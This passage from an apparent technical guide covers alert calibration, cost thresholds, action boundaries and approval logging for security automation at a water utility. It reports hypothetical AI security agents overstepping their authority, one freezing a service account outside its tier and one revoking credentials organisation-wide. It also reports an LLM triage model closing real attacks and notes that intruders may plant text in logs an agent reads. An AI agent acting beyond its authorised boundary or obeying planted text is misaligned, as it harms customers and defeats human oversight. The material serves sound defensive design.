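The multiplication is valid only if each new fact adds independent evidence. If the on-call engineer missed the 02:22 phone call because of an urgent repair, the same repair would also explain the missing order, so treating the missed call and the missing order as separate signs of an attack would count the same evidence twice.

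### What real alert counts look like

The best available field measurement comes from an office-style network. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) examines four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. Its SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. The researchers looked for the cause of each of the 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

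Only 1,114 of the alerts came from successful attacks, the 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign true positives. The researchers could not explain the other 24%, which may include attacks that nobody found. The share of alerts that are real is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but more than a quarter if failed attempts count too.

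The 0.01% also depends heavily on one intruder. One compromise of a database server produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, mostly because the intruder used the server for noisy login attempts elsewhere. Two other attacks produced the remaining 13. A quieter intruder would have left the centre's alert statistics almost unchanged. Over the full four years, the network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks.

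The water utility cannot assume this figure applies to it, because the centre lets outside researchers connect from anywhere in the world, which most control networks do not. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest nearly 1,000, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. If 0.01% of the utility's 204 alerts a year were real, it would receive one real alert about every 49 years.

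Laboratory tests usually err in the other direction. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) warns that research datasets contain an artificially high share of attacks, and cites one in which attacks make up 40% of the test data. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate alerts, 475 of 794 cases were real. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones, so about 84% of the alerts it accepted were real. With the same error rates, it would accept about 57 of the utility's 204 alerts, and 6.5% of the accepted alerts would be real.

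When attacks are rare, analysts may also get less practice at recognizing them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which participants judged simulated alerts. Some participants trained on a set in which 52% of the alerts were real, and others on a set in which 12% were. When they were all tested on a set with 32% real alerts, those trained on the 52% set found more of the attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Analysts on a control network that is seldom attacked may therefore be less accurate when a real alert arrives.

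Combining several detectors can overcome a low base rate. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) did this in a company with more than 50,000 employees and report that their model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. This result would be impossible if every detector reacted to the same harmless activity. A pump controller with one network sensor provides far less evidence to combine, although work orders, door logs and tank readings could add to it.

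### Turning a score into a probability

Calibration uses past alerts with known outcomes to translate scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve through them:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the score, and software fits $a$ and $b$ to the outcomes. If an office detector's past alerts gave $a=0.1$ and $b=-10$, scores of 80, 90 and 100 would become 12%, 27% and 50%.

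Isotonic regression requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose a detector's alerts with scores in the 70s proved real 6% of the time, those in the 80s 4%, and those in the 90s 10%, with 200 alerts in each group. The method treats the drop from 6% to 4% as chance and assigns both groups their combined rate of 5%. It can fit relationships between score and probability that Platt scaling cannot, but with few known attacks it may fit noise in the data.

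A reliability diagram shows how well predicted probabilities match outcomes. Analysts group alerts by predicted probability and plot the share of each group that proved real against the group's average prediction. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the predictions were too high. Small groups provide little evidence because their results vary by chance. If 20 alerts are correctly given a 15% probability, three will be real on average, but anything from one to five would be unsurprising.

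The utility has too few attacks to estimate a separate probability for each score. At 3.8 real alerts a year, it would have fewer than 40 after a decade. The 1.9% is therefore an average over all alerts above the threshold of 70 and does not account for the pump alert's score of 90. An alert scoring 90 probably deserves a higher starting estimate than one scoring 71, but nobody can say how much higher.

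Good calibration is also not enough. If the utility gave every alert a probability of 1.9%, its predictions would match the observed frequency in the long run, but they would not help an analyst decide which alert to examine first.

### When a calibration goes out of date

A model's calibration holds only while attacks stay as common as they were in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% probability of being an attack, and that figure was right on a test set in which 40% of events were attacks. The evidence raised the odds of an attack from 0.67 to 9, so events like this one are 13.5 times as common in attacks as in harmless traffic. At the utility's base rate of one attack in 50,000 events, the same event has about a 0.03% probability of being an attack.

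An engineer can correct for this with the same arithmetic, provided that harmless sessions and attacks still look as they did before. Harmless sessions may start to score higher if the utility replaces its controllers or hires a new maintenance firm. Attackers can also deliberately change how their sessions look. An intruder with a stolen login who knows that analysts look for work orders could file one, and a missing work order would then become less common in attacks. Only new outcomes can reveal such changes, and they accumulate slowly on a network with four attacks a year.

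The mix of alerts can shift abruptly, as it did at the research centre. About 2.7 million of the 14.4 million alerts that Yang and colleagues classified came from outside firms the centre had hired to test its defences. Most of these arrived in early 2022 and concerned Log4j, a serious software flaw that became public in late 2021. A calibration made just before the tests would have been badly wrong while they ran, and recalibrating during them would have led to errors afterwards. The record should state which period the calibration data cover and when somebody last checked the calibration against outcomes.

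### How probable is probable enough

A probability of 15% does not settle what to do, because the right response also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act on a real attack. If the probability of an attack is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and not acting one of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is worthwhile once the second is at least as large as the first, which happens at

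$$t^*=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Each possible response has its own threshold. With invented cost ratios, the pump alert at 15% compares as follows:

| Response | $C_{FP}:C_{FN}$ | Threshold | Justified at 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate the alert | 1:10 | 9.1% | Yes |
| Block new programs to the controller for a fixed time | 1:8 | 11.1% | Yes |
| Isolate the pumping station | 1:2 | 33.3% | No |

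Small changes in these figures would change which actions pass. If work orders were missing in more than about 14% of false alarms instead of 10%, the temporary block would no longer pass. With two malicious sessions a year instead of four, the probability would fall to 8.3% and even escalation would not pass.

Few operators would accept that last result, and they would probably be right, because an intruder in a pump controller seems far more than 10 times as bad as a phone call. At a ratio of 1:100, the threshold is 1%, so even an alert at 1.9% justifies the call. The utility would then escalate all 204 alerts a year, about four a week, which a small team can probably manage. The formula is useful partly because people have to state how bad they think each outcome would be, which they would otherwise leave vague, and can then notice when their figures are absurd.

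It also treats each response separately, although taking one changes the case for another. Once staff have blocked new programs, an intruder can do less through the controller. Leaving the station connected is then less risky, so the threshold for isolating it rises, unless harmful logic is already running.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes a detector useless. At the utility, waiting for the workstation's 03:00 logs could make sense if the tank is the only concern, but not if the new logic may be running the pump dry.

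### A simulated test of confidence displays

A recent study applied this threshold to the way alerts appear on an analyst's screen. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used UNSW-NB15, a laboratory dataset of network traffic with labelled attacks. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and compared three displays:

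- The baseline shows only the predicted label, malicious or benign.
- The misaligned display shows the model's raw confidence.
- The aligned display shows a calibrated probability, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation that takes costs into account.

The researchers used a fixed rule for each display instead of having analysts view them. The rules escalated alerts with a raw probability of at least 0.5 for the baseline, a raw probability of at least 0.7 for the misaligned display, and a calibrated probability of at least 0.0909 for the aligned one. The total cost counts one point for each false alarm and ten for each missed attack, and 0.0909 is the threshold for that 1:10 cost ratio.

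| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

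The aligned rule reduced the penalty score from the baseline by 83% for one model and 93% for the other. Much of this reduction follows from the study's design, because the researchers scored the rules with a 10:1 penalty but gave only the aligned rule a threshold derived from that penalty. They also changed the threshold and the calibration together, so the results can't separate their benefits. Testing a fourth rule with raw probabilities and a threshold of 0.0909 would have helped separate them.

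The case against raw confidence is even weaker. It assumes that analysts who see a raw number will wait for 0.7, which the study did not test. Even with that assumption, the misaligned rule had a slightly lower cost than the baseline for the random forest.

The aligned display also has a safety rule that escalates any alert with high uncertainty, defined as a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55. These alerts are already far above the escalation threshold of 0.0909, so the rule never changes a decision. A useful version would cover probabilities just below the threshold, where a small error in the estimate could cause a real alert to be closed.

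Chowdhury and Tanvir acknowledge that simulated behaviour and a single dataset limit their findings, and they have designed a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners. Until someone runs that trial, their study supports setting thresholds from costs but provides no evidence about how analysts respond to a display. The dataset also contains at least 32,490 attacks, the number that one rule missed. On a control network with four attacks a year, most of the extra escalations would be false alarms.

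### The pump controller's confidence entry

The analyst can now fill in the third part of the decision record:

| Confidence | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severity | High. The worst plausible change could damage the pump within minutes. |
| Raw score | 90, threshold 70. Not calibrated. |
| Event estimated | Someone without authority changed the pump's logic. |
| Probability | About 15% at 02:20. Before the work-order search: 1.9%. |
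| Basis | Assumed: 4 malicious sessions in 200,000 a year, 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms. Estimated by staff: order missing in 95% of attacks and 10% of false alarms. |
| Plausible range | 1.8% if attacks are ten times rarer. 27% if orders are missing in only 5% of false alarms. |
| Confidence in the evidence | Low. Nobody has measured the main inputs or read the program. |
| Next revision | When an engineer has compared the program, or after the 03:00 logs arrive. |

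The comparison could quickly raise the probability from 15% to 33.3%, the point at which isolation becomes worthwhile. The engineer would need to find something only about 2.8 times as common in attacks as in false alarms. A deleted safety limit, such as the instruction that stops the pump when its supply runs low, might well be enough.

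## Setting limits on what may be done in response

A cost threshold can show that a response is worth taking, but the analyst also needs permission to take it. The action boundary in the decision record specifies in advance which responses staff and software may take. The utility should write this boundary during working hours, when the people who know what each pump supplies are available.

### The ladder of responses

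The usual responses run from watching a suspected intruder to shutting down the process. Four properties help a utility decide how strictly to limit each one:

- Reversibility: whether staff can undo the response, and how quickly.
- Reach: how many machines, people and customers it affects.
- Physical effect: what it does to pumps, valves and water.
- Time to harm: how soon it could cause damage or an outage if the alert is false.

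For the pump alert, the ladder looks roughly like this:

| Response | Reversibility | Reach | Physical effect | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and collect logs | Nothing to undo | None | None | None |
| Throttle the workstation's traffic | Seconds | One machine | None | Hours, through slower repairs |
| Block new programs to the controller | Seconds | One controller | None directly | When an engineer next needs to load a repair |
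| Disable the engineering account | Minutes | Every engineer who shares it | None directly | At the next urgent repair |
| Isolate the workstation | Minutes | Every controller it programs | None directly | At the next urgent repair |
| Isolate the pumping station | Minutes for the network, perhaps longer for the pump | The station and the town | The control room loses contact with the pump, which may stop | About five hours if it stops |
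| Shut down the pump | Minutes to hours | The town | Water stops entering the tank | About five hours |

The order is only approximate. In an office, disabling one account is usually milder than isolating a machine, but here it locks out every engineer who shares the login, including one who may be trying to repair the pump.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions a machine may take at speed, and that each action be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Shutting down a pump that takes six hours to restart would not meet this requirement if the tank holds only five hours of supply.

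How far a response's effects spread depends on the state of the rest of the system. The network-repair software in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) checks which services and customers depend on a device, whether spare equipment can take over, and whether other work in progress could compound a failure. If the expected effects exceed a set limit, the software blocks the repair and passes the decision to a person. The same checks suit a pumping station, which the utility can isolate more safely when the standby pump works and no other station is out of service.

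A response can cause accidents and damage as well as lost service. The lecture notes *OT Incident Response* (OT Security Notes, 2026) warn that rebooting a control system can create a hazard, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that indiscriminate isolation and automated shutdowns could damage equipment.

A defence that lacks mild responses has to use more disruptive ones. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained software to protect an emulated plant with two water tanks. Apart from watching, the software could only reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots a machine, renews its credentials and changes its network address, and it can interrupt operations. Against three types of attack, the better of their two methods performed almost as well as a defender who could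 see the intruder's every step. However, Le and Stadler do not yet account for operational safety, and their model assumes that every action takes effect immediately.

Some designers compress the properties into one number. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which concerns faults in IT services and not attacks, scores each candidate action $a$ by how safely staff could reverse it:

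$$RC(a)=1-\frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,\bigl(1-r(a)\bigr)$$

Here $B(a)$ is the action's reach, $B_{\max}$ is the largest reach among the candidates in the current incident, and $r(a)$ is a reversibility rating from 0 to 1. The ratings come from 30 hand-labelled recoveries. For example, restoring an earlier configuration is rated 0.90, limiting traffic 0.45 and a restart 0.10. By default, the software acts without human approval when the score is at least 0.6.

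The score has a serious flaw because it depends on the reach of the other candidates. Suppose a restart has a reach of 10 and no other candidate has more. Its score is 1 − 1 × 0.9, or 0.1, so a person must review it. If somebody adds a candidate with a reach of 100, the restart's score becomes 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.91, and the software carries it out, even though the restart is just as risky as before. A fixed value for $B_{\max}$ would prevent this, but the formula would still not account for the risk of a pump running dry.

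### How SecODD defines a boundary

A more explicit method is to list what is permitted. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions, such as certain roads and weather, in which a car may drive itself. The paper applies the idea to software that can contain attacks without waiting for a person, and sets the boundary along four dimensions: assets $\mathcal{A}$, time windows $\mathcal{T}$, levels of data sensitivity $\mathcal{D}$ and permitted responses $\mathcal{P}$.

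$$\mathrm{ODD}_{\mathrm{sec}}\subseteq\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{T}\times\mathcal{D}\times\mathcal{P}$$

The right-hand side contains every combination of the four, and the boundary consists of the combinations that the organisation authorises. Whether an action is permitted therefore depends on the whole combination. For example, the software may isolate a test machine during normal operation but not necessarily during a migration.

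Kang and colleagues give an example for a company's SOC:

| Dimension | Authorised | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed identities | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved low-change windows | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
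| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several organisations' systems |

"Forbidden" can mean "never" or "only with two approvals". Staff can isolate a customer-facing service with two approvals, but revoking credentials across the organisation always breaches the framework. A utility should list the two categories on separate lines, because an analyst in a hurry may not know which meaning applies.

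The limits on responses can also be relaxed temporarily. A severe ransomware indicator, combined with recent proof that the relevant systems are intact, may permit isolating a production machine that the standing rules would otherwise keep connected.

At any moment, the software is in one of four control states:

- $s_0$, advisory: it proposes an action and a person decides.
- $s_1$, reversible automated: it acts alone, provided that rollback fits within a set time. The example is quarantining one machine.
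- $s_2$, high-impact automated: it takes serious actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards. The example is freezing an account that a critical service uses.
- $s_3$, halt: it stops and keeps only minimal authority.

Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can move the software between states. Three tiers set obligations for the states in which it advises or acts. Tier T1 covers advice and requires only ordinary AI governance. T2 covers reversible automation and requires a risk assessment, logging, rollback, secure updates and a way for people to override the software. T3 covers high-impact automation and adds formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and reports to a registry. Kang and colleagues also want organisations to measure the chance that a qualified person can intervene in time, since this affects whether human approval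 is a meaningful check.

### The migration that was missing from the boundary

Kang and colleagues test the framework on two invented failures. Their audit results are illustrative, and they measured no deployed SOC.

In one scenario, a T2 agent sees files being renamed in bulk on a critical application server, a common sign of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes the account that the service uses, so customers lose the service. The renaming was part of an approved migration, but nobody had encoded the migration window in the boundary.

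The audit finds that the action fell outside the boundary, but that the evidence, the speed of human override and the rollback all pass. It assigns responsibility for the missing migration data to the organisation that deployed the agent, and also examines the supplier's testing and the infrastructure provider's logs. It proposes limiting the agent to advice when information about planned changes is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending automation after repeated false alarms on the same kind of asset.

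Customers lost the service although the rollback passed, so a rehearsed reversal is not enough. The fallback to advice can also fail, because if nobody enters a migration in the change calendar, the calendar looks the same as on a day with no planned work. The water utility's analyst had the same problem with the absent work order.

The scenario also conflicts with the framework's categories. The paper gives freezing an account that a critical service uses as its example of a high-impact action, so a T2 agent should not have been able to do it. The temporary exception for severe ransomware indicators could also have allowed action on the same false alarm if the required proof of system integrity had been recent.

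In the other scenario, a T3 agent can revoke credentials across the whole organisation. Clocks drift during maintenance, one-time login codes start to fail, and the agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords. It locks out legitimate users before anyone reviews the decision. Kang and colleagues would remove this power from the agent and require two approvals. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent could only advise or halt, and staff could use narrower measures such as rate limits or a block on one source.

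### Other places to draw the line

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme for financial institutions that routes each action by its type, its reversibility, the severity of the finding and the stated confidence. In the paper's example, an email that seems to impersonate a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The severity is medium and the confidence is 0.71, so an analyst must countersign before the system holds the payment, even though staff can release it later.

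Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, also use three tiers but rely mainly on reversibility. The same number stands for quite different amounts of freedom in the three schemes:

| Scheme | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Advice only | Reversible containment runs automatically | High-impact actions run with prior authorisation, and some need two approvals |
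| Fatouros and colleagues | Searches and triage run automatically | Reversible containment needs an analyst's countersignature | Severe or hard-to-reverse actions need a named approval and a recorded reason |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Read-only searches run automatically | Reversible containment runs after a second AI agent checks the reasoning | Irreversible actions need human approval |

The schemes even disagree about which actions are reversible. Kang and colleagues use quarantining a machine as their standard example of a reversible action, while Vallabhaneni and colleagues put disconnecting a machine in their irreversible tier. Each position makes sense for some machines, since staff can reconnect a spare laptop without consequence but not a server that thousands of people were using. Limits that name the equipment they cover avoid this disagreement.

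Routing by confidence adds a useful check only if a score such as 0.71 is calibrated. Fatouros and colleagues have written a test of their routing against labelled cases but have not run it.

Suppliers now sell products that let customers set these limits. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* reports the security company's August 2026 claims that customers decide where its AI acts alone and where it waits for a person, and that they can trace and override every action. The company also says the AI carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. That figure measures use rather than accuracy, and the company gives no count of wrongful containment. It expected the new workflow features to become generally available later that quarter.

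How software enforces such a limit matters as much as where the customer sets it. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an instruction in a model's prompt is not enough of a barrier. If an agent must not disable a privileged account without approval, its login should lack that permission until someone approves. This advice is sound, particularly because an intruder may be able to plant text in the logs and emails the agent reads.

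Slankamenac also suggests that leaders may have to accept that one or two per cent of automatic actions will be mistakes. That figure is his guess, and it would be far too optimistic for the utility's detector. Only 1.9% of the detector's alerts are real, so if software acted on every alert, about 98% of its actions would be mistakes. If it acted only on alerts with no work order, about 85% would still be mistakes. An automatic response can be acceptable at such rates only if each mistake does almost no harm.

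### Testing the rule "automate what is reversible"

Kang and colleagues, Vallabhaneni and colleagues, and Slankamenac all allow reversible actions more freely than irreversible ones. This rule works well for a single office laptop but less well in a plant.

Isolating a pumping station's network is technically reversible, since a technician can reconnect it in minutes. But if the pump needs a signal from the control room, the isolation may stop it, and a town that has lost water pressure does not regain it as soon as the link returns. Vallabhaneni and colleagues would first test the isolation on a simulated copy of the network. The test would reveal, for instance, that the isolated machine is the only server translating names into network addresses, but it would reveal that a tank is emptying only if someone had also modelled the water.

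A block can also alert the attacker, and staff can't undo that by deleting the firewall rule. Cybersecurity agencies from five countries jointly recommend collecting evidence first and then choosing measures that avoid tipping off the intruder (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2020). TechTarget reports that an intruder who notices a response may change methods and stay in the network, and that CISA lists pre-emptive blocking and password resets among common mistakes. Acting too early can also destroy evidence held in a machine's memory, which is another objection to the resets in Le and Stadler's experiment.

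This advice suits an intruder who has been quietly copying files better than one who may have just rewritten a pump's logic. Secrecy gives defenders time to learn how far the intrusion extends, but that time is of little use if the pump could fail within minutes. A reasonable compromise is to copy the logs first if this takes only a minute or two, and then impose the block.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, study attacks that a plant detects correctly but too late to recover from. In their water-treatment testbed, a tank normally stands at 80 units, the alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows above 100. An attacker lets the level creep up to just below the alarm, then maximises the inflow and restricts the drain. By the time the operator responds, the level is 96. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and the level rises by about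 1.5 units a second, so it reaches 96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5 and the tank overflows even though the operator responded correctly.

Across three testbeds, 392 of the 517 attack scenarios that the researchers generated and validated (76%) passed the point of recovery. Their software searches for such scenarios, so this share is not an estimate of how often real attacks do the same. In 170 of the 392 cases, the recovery procedure was itself unsafe. For example, venting a stressed reactor at a simulated chemical plant raised the risk of releasing toxic gas. The attacker in this study can't change the controller's program, but the suspected intruder at the water utility may have done so.

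Software that can close alerts also needs limits, because closing an alert is a decision not to act. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports a test of a language model in a simulation of a large technology company's network. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it received but also 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then added fixed rules that sent alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts and let the model close others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. These rules reduced the danger but did not eliminate it. The model closed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge in three simulated worlds, but it closed four attacks in three new worlds.

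A better rule would be to automate an action only if staff can undo its consequences, not just the command, before those consequences cause harm. The rule should also specify how long people may wait before waiting becomes more dangerous than acting.

### Limits specific to operational technology

Some limits in a plant are physical. One example is a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If the detector receives its copy of the traffic through one, an intruder who takes over the detector can't use that link to command a pump. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends outbound-only connections where possible and says that monitoring and analysis systems should observe equipment and not control it.

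That conflicts with using SOC software to contain attacks inside the plant, because every containment command requires an inbound connection. NCSC does accept systems that block malicious traffic at network boundaries. The utility can satisfy both recommendations by limiting the detector to recommending blocks, which staff then apply at the plant's firewall through a separate connection.

Such a firewall may be able to block new programs while letting sensor readings through, because deep packet inspection examines the commands inside the traffic. It cannot do this with encrypted traffic unless it can decrypt the connection, and that ability makes it a more attractive target for intruders. The utility should test that its firewall recognises this controller's commands before writing the block into a boundary.

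A protected-asset list names equipment that automatic responses must leave alone. The utility's list might include the control-room screens and the link that carries the tank level. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes fixed rules that can bar any action against listed addresses or require approval before staff contain a medium-risk event. Fixed rules are easier to inspect and test than a model's judgement.

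Protecting a listed machine from automated action also benefits an intruder who reaches it. "Protected" should therefore mean that software may not act on the machine, but people still receive its alerts and can decide what to do. The list should identify the equipment itself as well as its address, because the address may have moved to another device since the utility last confirmed its asset list.

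Isolation needs similar exceptions. NCSC distinguishes cutting all of a site's external connections, cutting only the affected service, and isolating the site while data diodes still let essential readings out. A site with an undivided network may only be able to cut all its external connections. OT Security Notes' *Containment Strategies* recommends isolating supervisory systems while preserving the paths that control the process, and warning the control room first. A utility that wants a limited response during an attack has to divide its network accordingly beforehand.

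If a maintenance window isn't recorded, ordinary work can look like an attack, as in the migration scenario. Attacks can also go unnoticed during maintenance, because plants sometimes switch off monitoring rules to avoid false alarms. NCSC warns that intruders can also exploit the work-management system to hide malicious activity. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) show that safety procedures can create an opening for intruders. They linked a simulated chemical plant to real network tools and searched for routes from an intrusion to a critical failure. No route existed when the model treated each safety response as the end of an incident. When the model included the changes those responses make, such as opening a temporary diagnostic connection, the search found a route, and the researchers carried out its steps on the test bench.

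A maintenance window should suspend automatic containment but not detection. Someone should also confirm the work with the engineer assigned to it.

The strictest limit should apply to independent safety systems, the separate sensors and controllers that bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a physical limit, whatever the main controller is doing. Security tools may watch traffic to these systems but should be unable to block, reset or reprogram them, since a false alarm could otherwise remove the last protection against an accident. At the water utility, the instruction that stops the pump when its supply runs low is stored in the main controller, and a separately wired cut-out would still work if an intruder deleted it.

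### The pump controller's action boundary

The utility's boundary covers one controller and a few responses. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in IT operations, expects that software will gain authority through many such narrow permissions and not through one general one. The fourth part of the decision record might read:

| Action boundary | Entry |
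|---|---|
| Assets | The pump controller, the engineering workstation and the pumping station's network. |
| Time window | All hours. During confirmed maintenance, software may only advise. |
| Data sensitivity | The controller's program is confidential. Analysts may copy it for comparison but may not send it to outside services. |
| No approval needed | Watch, collect logs, compare the program with the approved copy. |
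| One approval | Block new programs to the controller for 30 minutes. |
| Two approvals | Isolate the pumping station, with a technician there to run the pump by hand. |
| Never | Security staff and tools may not alter the safety cut-out or reboot the controller. |
| Before a block | Copy the workstation's logs if this takes less than two minutes. |
| Longest wait | Until the operator judges that the pump may be running dry, or 15 minutes after the analyst requests a block. |

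The entry limits the block to "new programs" because the control room's start and stop commands are also writes to the controller, and blocking every write would prevent the operator from controlling the pump. The block will still stop an engineer from restoring the approved program over the network, who will have to use the controller's local port or ask for an exception.

The 30-minute limit keeps a forgotten block from obstructing Monday's repairs. A block that starts at 02:30 ends at 03:00, just as the workstation's next logs are due, so staff may well have to approve a second one. At the current 15% probability of an attack, the costs justify the block but not isolation, even with two approvals.

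A block does not stop a harmful program that is already running in the controller, so the operator can also start the standby pump and shut down the suspect one. This is part of running the waterworks and does not need the security team's permission.

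## Who approves an action, and whether approval works

In the water-utility case, the control-room engineer approves a block on new programs to the pump controller at 02:22, and the firewall applies it at 02:23. The fifth part of the decision record covers both events:

| Approval | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Tom Reid, SOC analyst, 02:21. |
| Approver | Helen Marsh, control-room engineer on duty. |
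| Authority | Action boundary, version 4: one approval for a 30-minute block. |
| Evidence seen | Decision record, version 2, saved at 02:21. |
| Alternatives offered | Keep watching, block new programs, isolate the station. |
| Decision and reason | Block. No work order, and the control room knows of no work. The pump can still be started and stopped. |
| Time and expiry | Approved 02:22. Expires 30 minutes after the block starts. |
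| Execution | Workstation logs copied first. Firewall rule active at 02:23, confirmed by reading the rule back. Ends 02:53. |

The authority line names the rule that allowed Marsh to decide, so a reviewer can tell a poor decision from a poor rule. The evidence line matters because the record keeps changing. Reid phoned the on-call engineer at 02:22 and got no answer, but Marsh was working from a version saved a minute earlier, so nobody should later assume she knew about the missed call. Rajhans recommends also logging which explanations a person opened before acting, but this would be weak evidence that the person read them, since 42% of participants in the same study said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely inspected the details.

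The request lists alternatives because an operator who sees only "approve" and "reject" has no way to choose a milder measure. The expiry limits the approval to the situation Marsh knew about. Her block ends before the 03:00 logs arrive, so she may have to renew it.

### Why the decision and its execution need separate entries

An approved block may never take effect, because the firewall can reject the rule or the connection to it can fail. The prototype in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* therefore records approval and execution in separate fields. After a firewall error, the approval stays "approved" and the execution becomes "failed". With a single status field, Reid could see "approved" and think the controller was protected, or could take "failed" to mean that Marsh had refused the block.

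The separation also helps after a crash. If the prototype stops halfway through an action, it compares its record with the firewall's actual rules when it restarts. It marks the action complete if the expected rule is there, and otherwise holds the incident for a person. It never repeats the action by itself, because the first attempt may have worked.

Each software agent needs its own identity in the log. If an AI agent requested the block through Reid's login, the log would attribute the request to him, and if the model proved faulty, nobody could find its other requests. The shared engineering account already hides which person took an action. Kang and colleagues want every command tied to the versions of the model, instructions and playbook (a scripted sequence of response steps) that produced it. A separate login also lets the utility suspend the agent without locking Reid out.

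### How a hash chain exposes tampering

An intruder has reason to alter the log, as does an employee who approved something unwise. An append-only log, where staff can add corrections but not change existing entries, makes this harder, though someone who controls the underlying storage may still get around the restriction. Kang and colleagues therefore include a hash chain among the checks an auditor should make.

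A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a one-character change produces a different code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also covers the code before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Suppose entry 41 records Marsh's approval at 02:22 and somebody changes the time to 02:12. Anyone who recalculates $h_{41}$ will get a different code from the stored one. If the culprit also replaces $h_{41}$, $h_{42}$ will no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

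Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all its codes, and deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain with no visible break. The utility therefore has to send the latest code regularly to a system that person cannot access, such as an outside auditor's. Even then, the chain reveals only changes made after an entry is recorded. If Marsh enters a false reason at 02:22, the chain will not show that it is false.

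A chain also cannot restore a log that no longer exists. On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants in Poland. A month later, CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, reported in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the intruders had reset the farms' firewalls to factory settings. Investigators could not recover complete logs from any of these devices. Kang and colleagues recommend copying evidence for high-impact systems through a one-way channel to a store that the software cannot rewrite. They also measure how much of the required evidence is available after an incident, and set the default pass mark at 95%.

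### Four ways to give approval

Marsh used approval before action, in which nothing happens until somebody agrees. With a veto window, the software announces an action and carries it out after a set delay unless somebody objects. A person can also authorize a class of actions in advance, so that software or an analyst can take them immediately and somebody reviews them later. Dual approval requires two people to agree.

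| Mode | If nobody answers | Main weakness | Possible use at the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | The attack continues while the phone rings | Block new programs to the controller |
| Veto window | The action goes ahead | Silence counts as consent | Extend a block that is about to expire |
| Authority in advance | The action has already happened | Mistakes come to light only afterwards | Stop a file-destroying program on an office computer |
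| Dual approval | Nothing happens | Staff have to reach two people | Isolate the pumping station |

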